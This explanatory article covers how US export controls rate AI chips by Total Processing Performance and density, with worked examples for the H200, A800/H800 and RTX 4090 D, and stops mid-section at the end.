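# How US export controls rate individual AI chips, and what this shows about ratings that rival states would have to agree

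## How a chip model gets its export-control rating

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get the US government's permission to sell certain processors to certain countries. Most of these processors are graphics chips and similar parts that do the matrix arithmetic behind large AI models. American firms, especially Nvidia, design many of the most powerful ones. The US introduced the first such controls in October 2022, with the stated aim of slowing China's military modernization. Each chip model gets a score from a published formula, and that score determines the model's category. The category and the destination together determine whether a sale needs a licence.

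The rating also matters outside trade law, because two rival states that wanted to limit or compare their computing power would need one roughly like it, and both would have to accept it. The US sets its rating alone, but companies have designed chips around it and the government has revised it under pressure, so it has a track record that an unused rating would lack.

### Who writes the rules, and why they reach Taiwan

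The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the Export Administration Regulations, mainly under the authority of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations include the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and technology that mostly have both civilian and military uses. Each entry has a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). AI chips fall under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical products. Computers that contain such chips fall under 4A090.

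Some products were already covered by another entry on the list, for instance because they encrypt data. BIS (2023) added ".z" paragraphs to nine other entries for these products. A product that belongs in the encryption entry 5A002 and also meets the thresholds for AI chips or computers is classified as 5A002.z, and BIS then controls it much as it would a 3A090 chip.

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them, and many go from Taiwan to a customer in Asia without passing through the United States. American law covers them anyway. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, a legal summary, gives four grounds on which BIS claims jurisdiction over a product:

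- it is of US origin;
- it leaves from the United States;
- it is foreign-made but contains more than a minimum share of US content (generally 25%, or 10% for sanctioned destinations);
- it is the "direct product" of certain US technology or production equipment.

The last of these, the foreign direct product rule, reaches furthest. According to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*, it applies even to goods with no US-origin content. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that using US design software or a US-designed machine in the factory is enough to bring a chip under the rule. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses one or the other. The version for advanced computing chips applies to chips going to any country, and BIS kept that worldwide scope when it overhauled the controls in November 2026, according to the law firm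 Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Category, licence requirement, review policy

Any proposed sale raises three questions, and it is easy to run them together:

1. Which category is the chip in? The answer depends on the product (its specifications and, for weaker chips, the market it is meant for) and is the same for a buyer in Toronto as for one in Beijing.
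2. Does a chip in that category need a licence for this destination and this customer?
3. If the seller applies for a licence, by what standard does BIS judge the application?

Nvidia's H200, a data-center chip in category 3A090.a, shows how far the answers can change independently of one another. The 3A090 entry gives "regional stability" as the main reason for control, and a separate section of the regulations lists the destinations where that reason triggers a licence requirement. In 2023 BIS set that list to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, excluding any country also in the more trusted groups A:5 or A:6. China is in D:5, the group of countries under a US arms embargo. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended the requirement worldwide. In May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen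 months.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, made the repeal formal. The requirement went back to the three country groups, and BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, from which it considers chips likely to leak to China. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only certain preapproved entities. The H200's score and category stayed the same throughout these changes.

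The second question depends on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chip is going. A chip bound for Germany still needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. A US-headquartered company can receive chips in the five added countries without a licence if the exporter files the required reports.

The third question has had several answers too. Under the 2023 rule BIS applied a presumption of denial to applications for Macau and group D:5, meaning that it would refuse them unless there was a strong reason not to. For most other destinations it applied a presumption of approval, and for some items it judged each application on its facts. That last standard, case-by-case review, is also the one BIS chose in November 2026 for chips going to data centers that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. (The H200 has since acquired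 a licensing tier of its own, which involves laboratory testing.)

So "the US has banned this chip" could refer to any of three decisions. Only the first is properly a rating, and it is the only one based on arithmetic.

### The formula

The full text of ECCN 3A090 appears in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction notice from February of that year. It gives the score the name Total Processing Performance (TPP):

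TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

"MacTOPS" is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can in theory perform each second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third (D = A × B + C). Most of a neural network's computation consists of this step. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry's datasheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. An exporter can therefore usually multiply the datasheet's operations per second by the number of bits, without doubling the result. Doubling it is an easy mistake that makes the score twice what it should be.

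The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips can use short, rough numbers or long, precise ones, and they usually perform twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long. Multiplying by the bit length cancels out this difference. In BIS's example, a chip reaches exactly 4,800 TPP with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If the two inputs differ in length, the longer one counts. The length of the accumulated total doesn't count, so an operation that multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds the products in 32 bits is still an 8-bit operation.

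Most AI chips support several precisions, and a chip's score can differ between them. BIS uses the highest score, so a designer cannot get a low rating by making a chip slow at 16 bits but leaving it fast at 8.

BIS counts only a chip's dense speed. The word "dense" comes from the dense matrix, in which most or all of the entries are non-zero, according to Qualcomm's explainer for its own products (2025). Some chips can skip a share of the zeros when a matrix has many of them, and their makers then advertise a higher "sparse" speed, often exactly double. The dense speed is a sensible choice for a rating because it depends only on the hardware and not, like the sparse speed, on the user's data.

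The regulations call for the maximum rate that is "theoretically possible", and assume this is the highest value the manufacturer claims in its own literature. (The printed text has "annual or brochure", apparently a slip for "a manual or brochure".) Nobody has to run the chip, so the rating is easy to produce, but its main input is a sales document. Manufacturers have commercial reasons to claim as much speed as they can, which normally pushes the figure up. A manufacturer whose chip is close to a threshold has an incentive to understate its speed, though on a plain reading the "theoretically possible" clause would still cover the chip.

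The second measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area, in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and one packaged chip may contain several. Only logic dies count, so memory dies in the same package are left out. The logic dies must also be made with non-planar transistors, which in practice means process generations of about 16 nanometres and below. Otherwise, a designer could lower the chip's density by adding a large, cheap die made with an older process.

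### The thresholds

BIS uses the two measures together. In 2023 it replaced a more complicated test with two paragraphs, 3A090.a and 3A090.b. Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules* (2023) describes the first as covering the most powerful data-center chips and the second as covering chips a step below them that are still useful for training large AI systems. A chip falls under a paragraph if it meets the conditions in either row for that paragraph.

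| Paragraph | Total Processing Performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

BIS published these values in 2025. Holland & Knight and Morrison Foerster list changes in the November 2026 rule that concern destinations, data centers and chip factories, but they list none to the thresholds.

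For a given score, each density threshold corresponds to an area of silicon. Suppose a data-center chip scores 2,000. If its advanced logic silicon covers about 338 square millimetres or less, its density is at least 5.92 and the chip is in 3A090.a. Between 338 and 625 square millimetres, it is in 3A090.b. Above 625, it is in neither. At a score of 2,400, the other row of paragraph b applies, and the chip would need more than 1,500 square millimetres to fall outside both paragraphs. Standard lithography machines cannot print a single die much larger than about 860 square millimetres, so the designer would have to pay for at least two very large dies for middling performance. Below a score of 1,600, the chip is outside both paragraphs whatever its density.

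The rules include a density test because buyers can link chips together. If the rules limited only TPP, buyers could reach the same total performance by buying more small, efficient chips. The density test means the permitted chips use a lot of silicon for the work they do.

In the 2025 text, data-center chips in 3A090.b, but not those in 3A090.a, could qualify for a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which lets an exporter make certain sales after notifying BIS, without a full licence. There is also an exemption for chips below 4,800 that their makers neither design nor market for data centers, which mostly benefits gaming cards.

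A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors, if it moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of package or stack. BIS (2024) added it in December of that year. The rule does not use TPP, and it does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing.

### The H200, worked through

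Nvidia's published specifications for the H200 give 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second on the chip's matrix units. That figure assumes sparsity, which on this chip doubles the rate, so the dense figure is half of it:

1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5 trillion operations per second

989.5 × 16 bits = 15,832 TPP

The formula as BIS writes it gives the same score. Halving 989.5 gives 494.75 MacTOPS, and 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. The other precisions also have to be checked, because the highest score counts.

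| Precision | Nvidia's figure, trillions per second | Dense figure | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 67 (dense) | 67 | 4,288 |
| 16-bit | 1,979 (sparse) | 989.5 | 15,832 |
| 8-bit | 3,958 (sparse) | 1,979 | 15,832 |

The H200 scores 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 threshold, which is enough on its own to place it in 3A090.a. Its density does not change the outcome, but with a die of about 814 square millimetres it is roughly 19.4, also more than three times the relevant threshold. Including sparsity would wrongly double the H200's score to 31,664.

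The H200's score is very probably 15,832, not the roughly 18,500 that some secondary accounts give. At 16 bits, a score of 18,500 would require about 1,156 trillion dense operations per second, about 17% more than Nvidia claims. A rough outside check also supports the lower score. The November 2026 rule uses a threshold of 12 million TPP for the total computing power that a data center may provide to Chinese companies, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 758 chips, while dividing by 18,500 gives 649.

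### Four routes to a classification

The exporter is responsible for knowing the ECCN of what it ships, and in most cases the government does not do this calculation or assign the code. Shipping Solutions, which sells export software, says an exporter's usual options are to work out the code itself, ask the manufacturer or ask BIS.

Companies ordinarily self-classify their chips by comparing the specifications with the thresholds on the control list. They do not need BIS to confirm the classification before export. Manufacturers often pass their classification on to customers, and distributors tend to adopt it. For encryption products, BIS explicitly says that later exporters may rely on the producer's published classification. Chip factories and packaging firms face a stricter rule. Since January 2025, they have had to presume that many advanced chips fall under 3A090.a unless they can show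 otherwise.

A company that is unsure how its chip is classified can file a formal classification request through BIS's online system. BIS's guidelines ask the company to identify the item by model or part number. The company also proposes an ECCN or explains which ambiguities kept it from doing so. BIS replies with a classification and a tracking number, called a CCATS number. BIS also offers oral guidance, but it does not give definitive classifications by phone, according to its *Commodity Jurisdiction* page.

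A classification tells the company where its item sits on the Commerce list, but it is not evidence that the item falls under the Commerce Department's rules. BIS (2010) stated this limit explicitly, and the current regulations repeat it. *Preparing Successful Commodity Jurisdictions and CCATS Requests* (2021), a set of slides by Torres Law, describes the answer as a binding product classification that does not bind the State Department, which controls military items.

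The third route is an advisory opinion, which suits questions of interpretation better than calculations. A company describes its situation in writing, and BIS replies with its view of how the rules apply. BIS can later change its view. In January 2009 it advised that renting out computing power over a network was not subject to the export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Cloud companies relied on that position for years. The November 2026 rule materially narrowed it, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

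The fourth route starts with BIS, which tells a named firm in an "is informed" letter that it needs a licence for a given product. The letter takes effect without a published rule. It is not strictly a classification, because the chip's ECCN and TPP stay the same and only the recipient's licence requirement changes. For that firm, the practical result may be the same as a move to a stricter category. BIS kept this power in its latest rule, under which it can impose the new data-center requirement by informing a party that specified items present an unacceptable risk (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

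Outsiders see little of this process. A self-classification stays inside the company unless the company publishes it, and BIS sends a formal classification to the applicant. The 2018 Act requires BIS to withhold this kind of business information unless BIS determines that release is in the national interest, with limited exceptions for congressional committees. BIS's public *Advisory Opinions* page carries only a selection, some of it redacted under the same law. The public tends to learn of BIS's letters to companies when a publicly traded company has to tell its shareholders. A foreign government can redo the TPP calculation from a datasheet, but it generally cannot look up what BIS told Nvidia about a particular part.

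The penalty for a mistake falls on the company that made the shipment. The 2018 Act provides for civil fines of up to $300,000 per violation (a sum that rises with inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can impose these fines without proving intent. Wilful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and prison terms of up to 20 years. A shipment of AI servers can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so exporters have more to fear from the civil limit based on transaction value than from the $300,000 one. BIS can leave most of the classifying to industry because firms that miscalculate a chip's rating have a great deal to lose.

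### One number per model, set by one government

TPP rates chip models rather than individual chips. Every H200 of a given part number has a score of 15,832, whether it is new or worn, and whether it runs a chatbot, simulates weapons or sits unused. The inputs, a claimed peak speed and a die area, are properties of the design, so an inspector only has to identify a unit's model to know its rating.

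"Type" here means the exact part, which can be narrower than the product name. Nvidia also sells the H200 as a plug-in card, the H200 NVL, which it advertises at 1,671 trillion sparse 16-bit operations per second. By the same method, that version scores 13,368. The two products share a chip design and a family name, but their ratings differ by about 16%. Both are far above 4,800, so the difference doesn't affect their category, but near a threshold a difference of that size could put two versions of a chip in different categories.

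TPP is also a unilateral rating, which a single state sets and can change alone. For example, BIS put the November 2026 rule on public display on 16 November, and the rule took effect on the 19th, before the public comment period. The law that gives BIS its authority exempts it from the usual duty to consult first. BIS (2026) described the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had earlier backed a bill on remote access, apparently because it believed it needed new powers from Congress. BIS then went ahead by regulation.

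A state that writes a unilateral rule also gets the first say on what its older rules meant. In the rule's preamble, BIS said that an existing control on chips "for" Chinese companies had never applied only when those companies were the recipients or end users, and it advised firms in violation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls several of the rule's assertions about past deployments contestable. An American company can contest them in court or in a comment letter, but China has no standing to do so.

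An agreed rating binds two or more states because each has accepted it. The computer performance metrics that several governments once shared are a precedent. BIS treats rules that implement multilateral agreements as a separate class, and in 2023 it acknowledged the concern that unilateral controls put US companies at a disadvantage. With an agreed rating, neither party could change the 4,800 threshold in three days or reinterpret it in a preamble without the other noticing and objecting. The formula would be easy to carry over, since it is short, public and applies to any manufacturer's chips. The datasheet figures would be harder to agree on. BIS can accept Nvidia's brochure as the main input because Nvidia has to answer to the US government if the figure is false. The US government has far less power to hold a Chinese manufacturer to its published figures, and Beijing has equally little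 power over Nvidia.

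## The A800 and H800: chips altered to pass the first rule

The US government restricted certain AI chips by name six weeks before it published a formula for rating them. On 26 August 2022 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 and H100 data-center chips to China or Russia. The A100 was then a standard chip for training AI models, and its successor, the H100, was not yet on sale. WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China* quotes the securities filing in which Nvidia disclosed the requirement five days later. Nvidia's smaller American competitor AMD also received a notice, and later told shareholders that it could not ship its MI250 and MI250X chips to either country without a licence.

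Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales (Fortune, 2022). According to a summary of the filing on finanzen.at, those sales were at risk if customers did not want to buy Nvidia's alternative products. So Nvidia was already considering substitutes when it made its first public statement on the restriction.

The notice to Nvidia also required a licence for any future Nvidia chip whose peak performance and chip-to-chip data rate both reached thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100", which was already on the market. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market* reports that AMD believed its older MI100 was unaffected. That is consistent with the threshold of 4,800 that BIS announced that October. By AMD's published speeds and the formula BIS uses today, the MI100 scores about 2,950, below the threshold, and the MI250 scores about 5,790, above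 it.

### The October 2022 test

BIS released its first public rule for AI chips on 7 October. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created categories 3A090 and 4A090, required a licence for exports to China and set a presumption of denial for most applications. A chip fell under 3A090 only if it met two conditions, as eeNews Europe reported:

- Its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by their bit length came to 4,800 or more.
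- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The count covered both directions and all of the chip's inputs and outputs, apart from its connections to working memory.

The first condition is very close to today's TPP. The second, interconnect bandwidth, suited BIS's concern with supercomputers. BIS later described these as typically having thousands of cores that work in parallel over a high-speed interconnect.

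Nvidia's datasheet gives the A100 a dense speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

312 × 16 = 4,992

That is 4% above the threshold. The A100's link to other chips, a proprietary connection called NVLink, runs at 600 GB/s, exactly the minimum needed to meet the second condition. The H100 was well above both limits, with a score of 15,832 (the same as the H200's) and a link speed of 900 GB/s.

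### What Nvidia changed

In November 2022 Reuters reported that Chinese server makers were advertising a new Nvidia chip, the A800. A distributor's specifications listed a chip-to-chip rate of 400 GB/s (Reuters text in Euronews, 2022). Notebookcheck described the A800 as otherwise essentially the same as the A100. Nvidia followed it in early 2023 with the H800, a version of the H100 altered in the same way.

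| Chip | Dense 16-bit operations, trillions per second | Score | NVLink, GB/s | In 3A090 from October 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 400 | No |

The H800 scored more than three times the processing threshold and was still outside the category. (Nvidia also cut its speed at 64 bits, a precision that matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI training.)

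An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control and cannot be programmed to exceed it". The second half of that statement matters because the rule also covered chips that could be programmed to reach 600 GB/s. If customers could have removed the A800's limit with software, the rule would still have covered the chip.

The spokesperson also said that the A800 went into production in the third quarter. Even if this meant Nvidia's fiscal quarter, which ended in late October, production began no more than about three weeks after the rule appeared, so Nvidia almost certainly based the chip's design on the terms of the August notice. Nvidia declined to say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department about the chip, and the department declined to comment.

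### What the slower link cost

Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. Chips in the same server, usually eight, do this over NVLink. Traffic between servers goes over a separate, slower network, often InfiniBand. Nvidia cut only the NVLink rate.

The cut in NVLink speed slows training less if the chips can keep calculating while data move. Suppose, with invented figures, that each training step on H100s takes 80 milliseconds of calculation and 20 milliseconds of exchange over NVLink. On H800s the exchange takes 900 ÷ 400 = 2.25 times as long, or 45 milliseconds. If the chips can't calculate during the exchange, a step takes 125 milliseconds instead of 100, or 25% longer. If engineers can overlap the two completely, a step takes about 80 milliseconds on either chip, and the only effect of the cut is extra work for the engineers.

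The best-documented attempt at this comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its December 2024 technical report on the model DeepSeek-V3 describes training on 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek says the final run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster.

V3 consists largely of small subnetworks called experts, and each piece of text passes through only a few of them. The experts sit on different chips, which must exchange a lot of data. DeepSeek reported that communication between servers would have taken about as long as the calculation, so its engineers scheduled the two to overlap. They also sent each piece of text to no more than four servers and set aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip to manage communication. They avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits single matrix multiplications across several chips and needs very fast links. In a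 2025 paper, DeepSeek engineers attributed this choice to the H800's reduced NVLink bandwidth.

The export rule accounts for only part of this effort. Much of the work dealt with the InfiniBand network, which gave each chip about 50 GB/s in each direction. Clusters of H100s commonly use the same equipment, so DeepSeek would probably have reserved some of those 20 blocks (which together make up about 15% of the chip) even with unaltered hardware. Its report is good evidence that a skilled team could cope with the cut, but DeepSeek didn't publish the same run on H100s, so the report doesn't show how much the cut reduced performance.

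The alterations may have hurt less skilled teams more, at least until they could copy DeepSeek's published methods. Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, told Reuters that the A800 was a significant downgrade for data centers that use thousands of chips, according to ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List*. He was judging from the specifications in the week the chip became public.

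Sales suggest that buyers found the altered chips good enough. China at times made up as much as a quarter of Nvidia's data-center revenue. Fortune (2024) reported that the share fell to a mid-single-digit percentage only after the US tightened its rule in October 2023. Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* attributed the decline to US licensing requirements. But Chinese companies had few other sources of comparable chips, so strong sales do not prove that they thought the H800 was nearly as good as the H100.

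### Why BIS dropped the interconnect condition

BIS removed the condition on 17 October 2023, about eleven months after the A800 became public. Its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), attributes the change to public comments, recent technological developments, and BIS's analysis of how the earlier rule had affected national security. In the new rule, BIS wrote that it had learned of additional chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it already controlled. It said the considerations behind the revision came from open-source reporting, public comments and the intelligence community.

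BIS did not name the chips, but it almost certainly meant the ones Nvidia had designed for China. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, noted that Nvidia had designed those chips around the interconnect speed parameter. BIS also published no measurements to support "nearly comparable". A government acting alone can base a rule on an assessment it doesn't share, but a rival state asked to accept a tighter limit on the same grounds would want to see the test results.

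The public comments explain less than the press release implies. BIS received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule and sorted them into 78 topics, only one of which concerned the data-transfer condition. That commenter asked BIS to explain how to calculate the rate, not to drop the condition. BIS replied that it "retains this parameter" in the revised entry, but the revised entry contains no such condition. The sentence is probably left over from an earlier draft. BIS also said that it had worked extensively with its technical advisory committees on the new parameters, and the idea of dropping the condition may have come from them.

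BIS accepted more of what commenters said about the arithmetic. Several complained that the calculation was unclear, and one pointed out that the rule did not define "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition. BIS agreed and wrote the more exact TPP formula. It had considered publishing a practitioner's guide to the old calculation, but decided a simpler rule would be better.

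BIS rejected other requests. One commenter wanted an exemption for computers that contained a single controlled chip, and BIS answered that exporters could then get around the rule by building chips into larger equipment. Another asked for a longer delay before such rules took effect. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. It delayed most of the 2023 rule by 30 days, but on 23 October it told Nvidia that the new requirement applied immediately to several of the company's chips, including the A800 and H800.

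A third commenter wanted BIS to move the new categories into the number series for controls that only the US maintains. BIS refused because it planned to submit them for adoption by all members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. BIS therefore hoped from early on that other governments would accept its rating, although China is not a member of the group.

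Removing the interconnect condition was enough to catch both altered chips, because each scored above 4,800. BIS aimed the new density test at buyers who link many smaller chips instead. Putting several small chips on one circuit board would not have avoided even the 2022 rule, since the score applied to the whole board. CSET suggests that officials wanted to lower the threshold to 1,600 to catch these smaller chips, but that a threshold of 1,600 alone would also have covered discontinued data-center chips and gaming cards. Density helps separate newer, more efficient designs from older ones.

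If BIS had removed the interconnect condition without adding the density test, Nvidia could have disabled about 4% of the A100's processing, lowered its score to 4,790 and sold it freely with NVLink at full speed. The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres, so the trimmed chip would have a density of 5.8. That puts it in 3A090.b under the 2023 thresholds, so BIS could still require a licence to export it to China.

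### Whether a second condition weakens a rule

Nvidia's altered chips seem to support the general argument that if a rule applies only when a chip meets two conditions, a designer will avoid whichever condition is cheaper to avoid. This reasoning is valid but limited. Let *p* be the cost to a company, in redesign and lost sales, of getting under the processing limit, and *i* the cost of getting under the interconnect limit.

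- If a chip must meet both conditions to be controlled, escape costs the smaller of *p* and *i*.
- With the processing condition alone, escape costs *p*.
- If either condition is enough for control, the company has to get under both limits, which costs at least the larger of the two.

Adding a second required condition can therefore make a rule easier to escape but never harder. In 2023, BIS moved partly from the first arrangement to the third. A score of 4,800 is now enough for a chip to be controlled, but lower-scoring chips still face a double condition, since they are controlled only if they also reach a minimum density. To escape by lowering density, however, a designer has to use extra silicon in every chip.

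The H800 fits the argument well. To bring the H100 under 4,800, Nvidia would have had to remove about 70% of its processing power, which software scheduling could not make up for. It instead removed 56% of the NVLink bandwidth, which software could partly offset. The A800 fits less well, because a 4% cut in processing power would also have taken the A100 out of the category in October 2022. Most customers would surely have preferred that to losing a third of the link speed. Nvidia may have been cautious, because the phrase "roughly equivalent to the A100" left it unclear whether 4% was enough. It may also have wanted one method that would work for the H100 too. Either way, the best change for a company is not always the one that weakens the chip least.

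The 2022 rule's interconnect limit did impose a burden, and BIS could have made it heavier by lowering the limit. It had set the limit at exactly the A100's speed, so a chip with a modestly slower link could pass. In the invented example above, overlapping hides the slow link completely as long as the exchange takes less than 80 milliseconds, which requires a link speed of about 225 GB/s or more. A limit of 200 GB/s would therefore have slowed training however well the engineers did their work. BIS did not explain publicly why it removed the condition instead of tightening it. The 2022 rule was probably weak as much because the limit was too high as because it restricted only chips that met both conditions.

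The double condition also usefully excluded many products that were of little use for training large models, because chips with fast arithmetic and slow links are hard to combine in large numbers. Powerful gaming cards were the main example, since they have no fast link to other cards. Once BIS dropped the interconnect condition, the fastest of these cards exceeded 4,800 and fell into the same category as the A100. BIS then needed another way to treat them more lightly, so it considered whether a chip's maker had designed or marketed it for data centers.

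## Gaming cards and the test of what a chip is marketed for

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, went on sale in October 2022, a few days after the first AI chip rule appeared. It came under export controls a year later, along with other gaming cards, when BIS dropped the interconnect condition.

The score comes from the card's tensor cores, units that do matrix arithmetic. Games use them to sharpen images and generate extra frames, and AI programs use them for most of their work. The 4090 has 512 of them. Each performs 512 operations per clock cycle at 8 bits, and the card's advertised top speed is 2.52 billion cycles per second:

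512 × 512 × 2.52 billion = 660.6 trillion operations per second

660.6 × 8 bits = 5,285 TPP

That is about 10% above the 4,800 threshold, and it agrees with the 5,286 reported in 3DTested's *Nvidia launches China-specific RTX 4090D Dragon GPU*.

### An exemption and a notification

The 2023 rule has two provisions that reduce its effect on consumer products. One is a note to 3A090 that completely exempts a chip if it scores below 4,800 and is "not designed or marketed" for use in data centers. The exporter decides whether its chip qualifies and doesn't have to tell anyone. BIS said it wanted to keep the new thresholds from catching more and more of these chips over time.

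The other provision, the Notified Advanced Computing exception, covers consumer chips that score 4,800 or more as well as data-center chips in 3A090.b. Before the first shipment to China under a purchase order, the seller notifies BIS, which then has 25 calendar days to review the sale with other agencies. If nobody objects, the seller receives a confirmation number and can ship. Otherwise, the seller needs an ordinary licence, which BIS would normally refuse under the 2023 policy. The exception never covers sales to military users. BIS expected the rule to result in about 3,000 notifications a year, compared with 200 licence applications.

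For a sale to China, the two provisions combine with the thresholds as follows:

| Chip | Designed or marketed for data centers | Neither designed nor marketed for data centers |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence | Notification |
| 3A090.a, TPP below 4,800 but high density | Licence | Exempt |
| 3A090.b | Notification | Exempt |

On these terms, Nvidia could have notified BIS and waited, although the press widely described the 4090 as banned in China. Nvidia designed a new card instead, perhaps because a 25-day review that might end in refusal is awkward for a product sold through shops.

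BIS's summary of its November 2026 rule lists no change to either provision. The rule amends the parts of the regulations that contain them, but repealing the AI Diffusion Rule would have required that anyway, because the Diffusion Rule had added licence exceptions and a control on AI model weights to the same parts. So the exemption and the exception are probably still in force on similar terms.

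### The RTX 4090 D

Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 D for China at the end of December 2023. It uses the same large chip as the RTX 4090, the AD102, which has 72 processing clusters. TechPowerUp reports that Nvidia enables 64 of them on the 4090 and 57 on the 4090 D. Each cluster contains both graphics units and tensor cores, so the cut removed about 11% of each. The official specifications contradicted an early rumour that Nvidia had reduced only the tensor cores, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's Cut-Down GeForce RTX 4090D For China Is Now Official*.

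| | RTX 4090 | RTX 4090 D |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters enabled | 64 | 57 |
| General-purpose (CUDA) cores | 16,384 | 14,592 |
| Tensor cores | 512 | 456 |
| Ray-tracing cores | 128 | 114 |
| Top clock speed | 2.52 GHz | 2.52 GHz |
| Memory | 24 GB at 1,008 GB/s | 24 GB at 1,008 GB/s |
| TPP | 5,285 | 4,707 |

The card would have scored 4,789 with a 58th cluster, still below the threshold of 4,800. Nvidia instead left a margin of 2%, or about 50 megahertz of clock speed. That margin matters because other companies build most GeForce cards around Nvidia's chips, and they often sell versions with a higher clock speed. Galax shipped its 4090 D without raising the clock speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090D GPU For China Tested* attributes this to the risk of going over 4,800 again. Nvidia also gave the card a new device ID, which stops owners from installing the original 4090's firmware.

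The 4090 D was only slightly slower than the original 4090 for gaming. The review site Expreview tested 16 games and found it 5.5% slower on average, or 5.8% with ray tracing on. The largest drop was 7.6%, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia's made-for-China RTX 4090D is only 5% slower in gaming performance*. Games depend heavily on memory, which was unchanged. For AI work, TweakTown's *GALAX GeForce RTX 4090D is 5% slower for gaming* reports a 10% loss and Wccftech reports 6%, though both drew on Expreview's tests. A program that keeps the tensor cores fully busy should lose close to 11% of its speed. The new card cost 12,999 yuan (about $1,835), the same as the original at its Chinese launch.

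Peddie, in *Nvidia 24GB RTX 4090D Dragon for China*, objected that data centers could buy about 12% more cards. He is right about total processing power, since nine 4090 Ds have slightly more than eight 4090s. But the cards have no fast link between them, so the extra card helps more with jobs that split into independent pieces, such as answering many users at once, than with training one large model.

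Nvidia's next flagship for China, the RTX 5090 D, has nearly the same specifications as the worldwide RTX 5090, but its advertised AI speed is 29% lower, at 2,375 trillion operations per second instead of 3,352 (3DTested's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance*). Those are sparse figures at 4 bits, so the dense score is 2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750. The full RTX 5090 scores 6,704. (Nvidia later had to fit gaming cards to a limit on memory bandwidth too.) The formula worked well here, because Nvidia reduced the capability that worried BIS and left the graphics alone. But the exemption's fixed limit of 4,800 will catch more gaming cards as they get faster, which BIS wrote the exemption to avoid.

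### Same silicon, different market

A score below 4,800 does not by itself exempt the 4090 D from 3A090.a. Its AD102 chip measures about 609 square millimetres, which gives the card a performance density of about 7.7, high enough to fall in that category. The card avoids it only because Nvidia neither designs nor markets the 4090 D for data centers.

Nvidia also sells the AD102 in a data-center card, the L40. Its datasheet lists a dense speed of 362 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 2,896 and a density of about 4.8. That puts the L40 in 3A090.b, so exporting it to China requires at least a notification. The 4090 D requires nothing, although it uses the same chip design and scores over 60% higher.

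The 2023 preamble defines neither "designed" nor "marketed", and it doesn't specify whose design or marketing counts. Someone who had to apply the test could look at several kinds of evidence:

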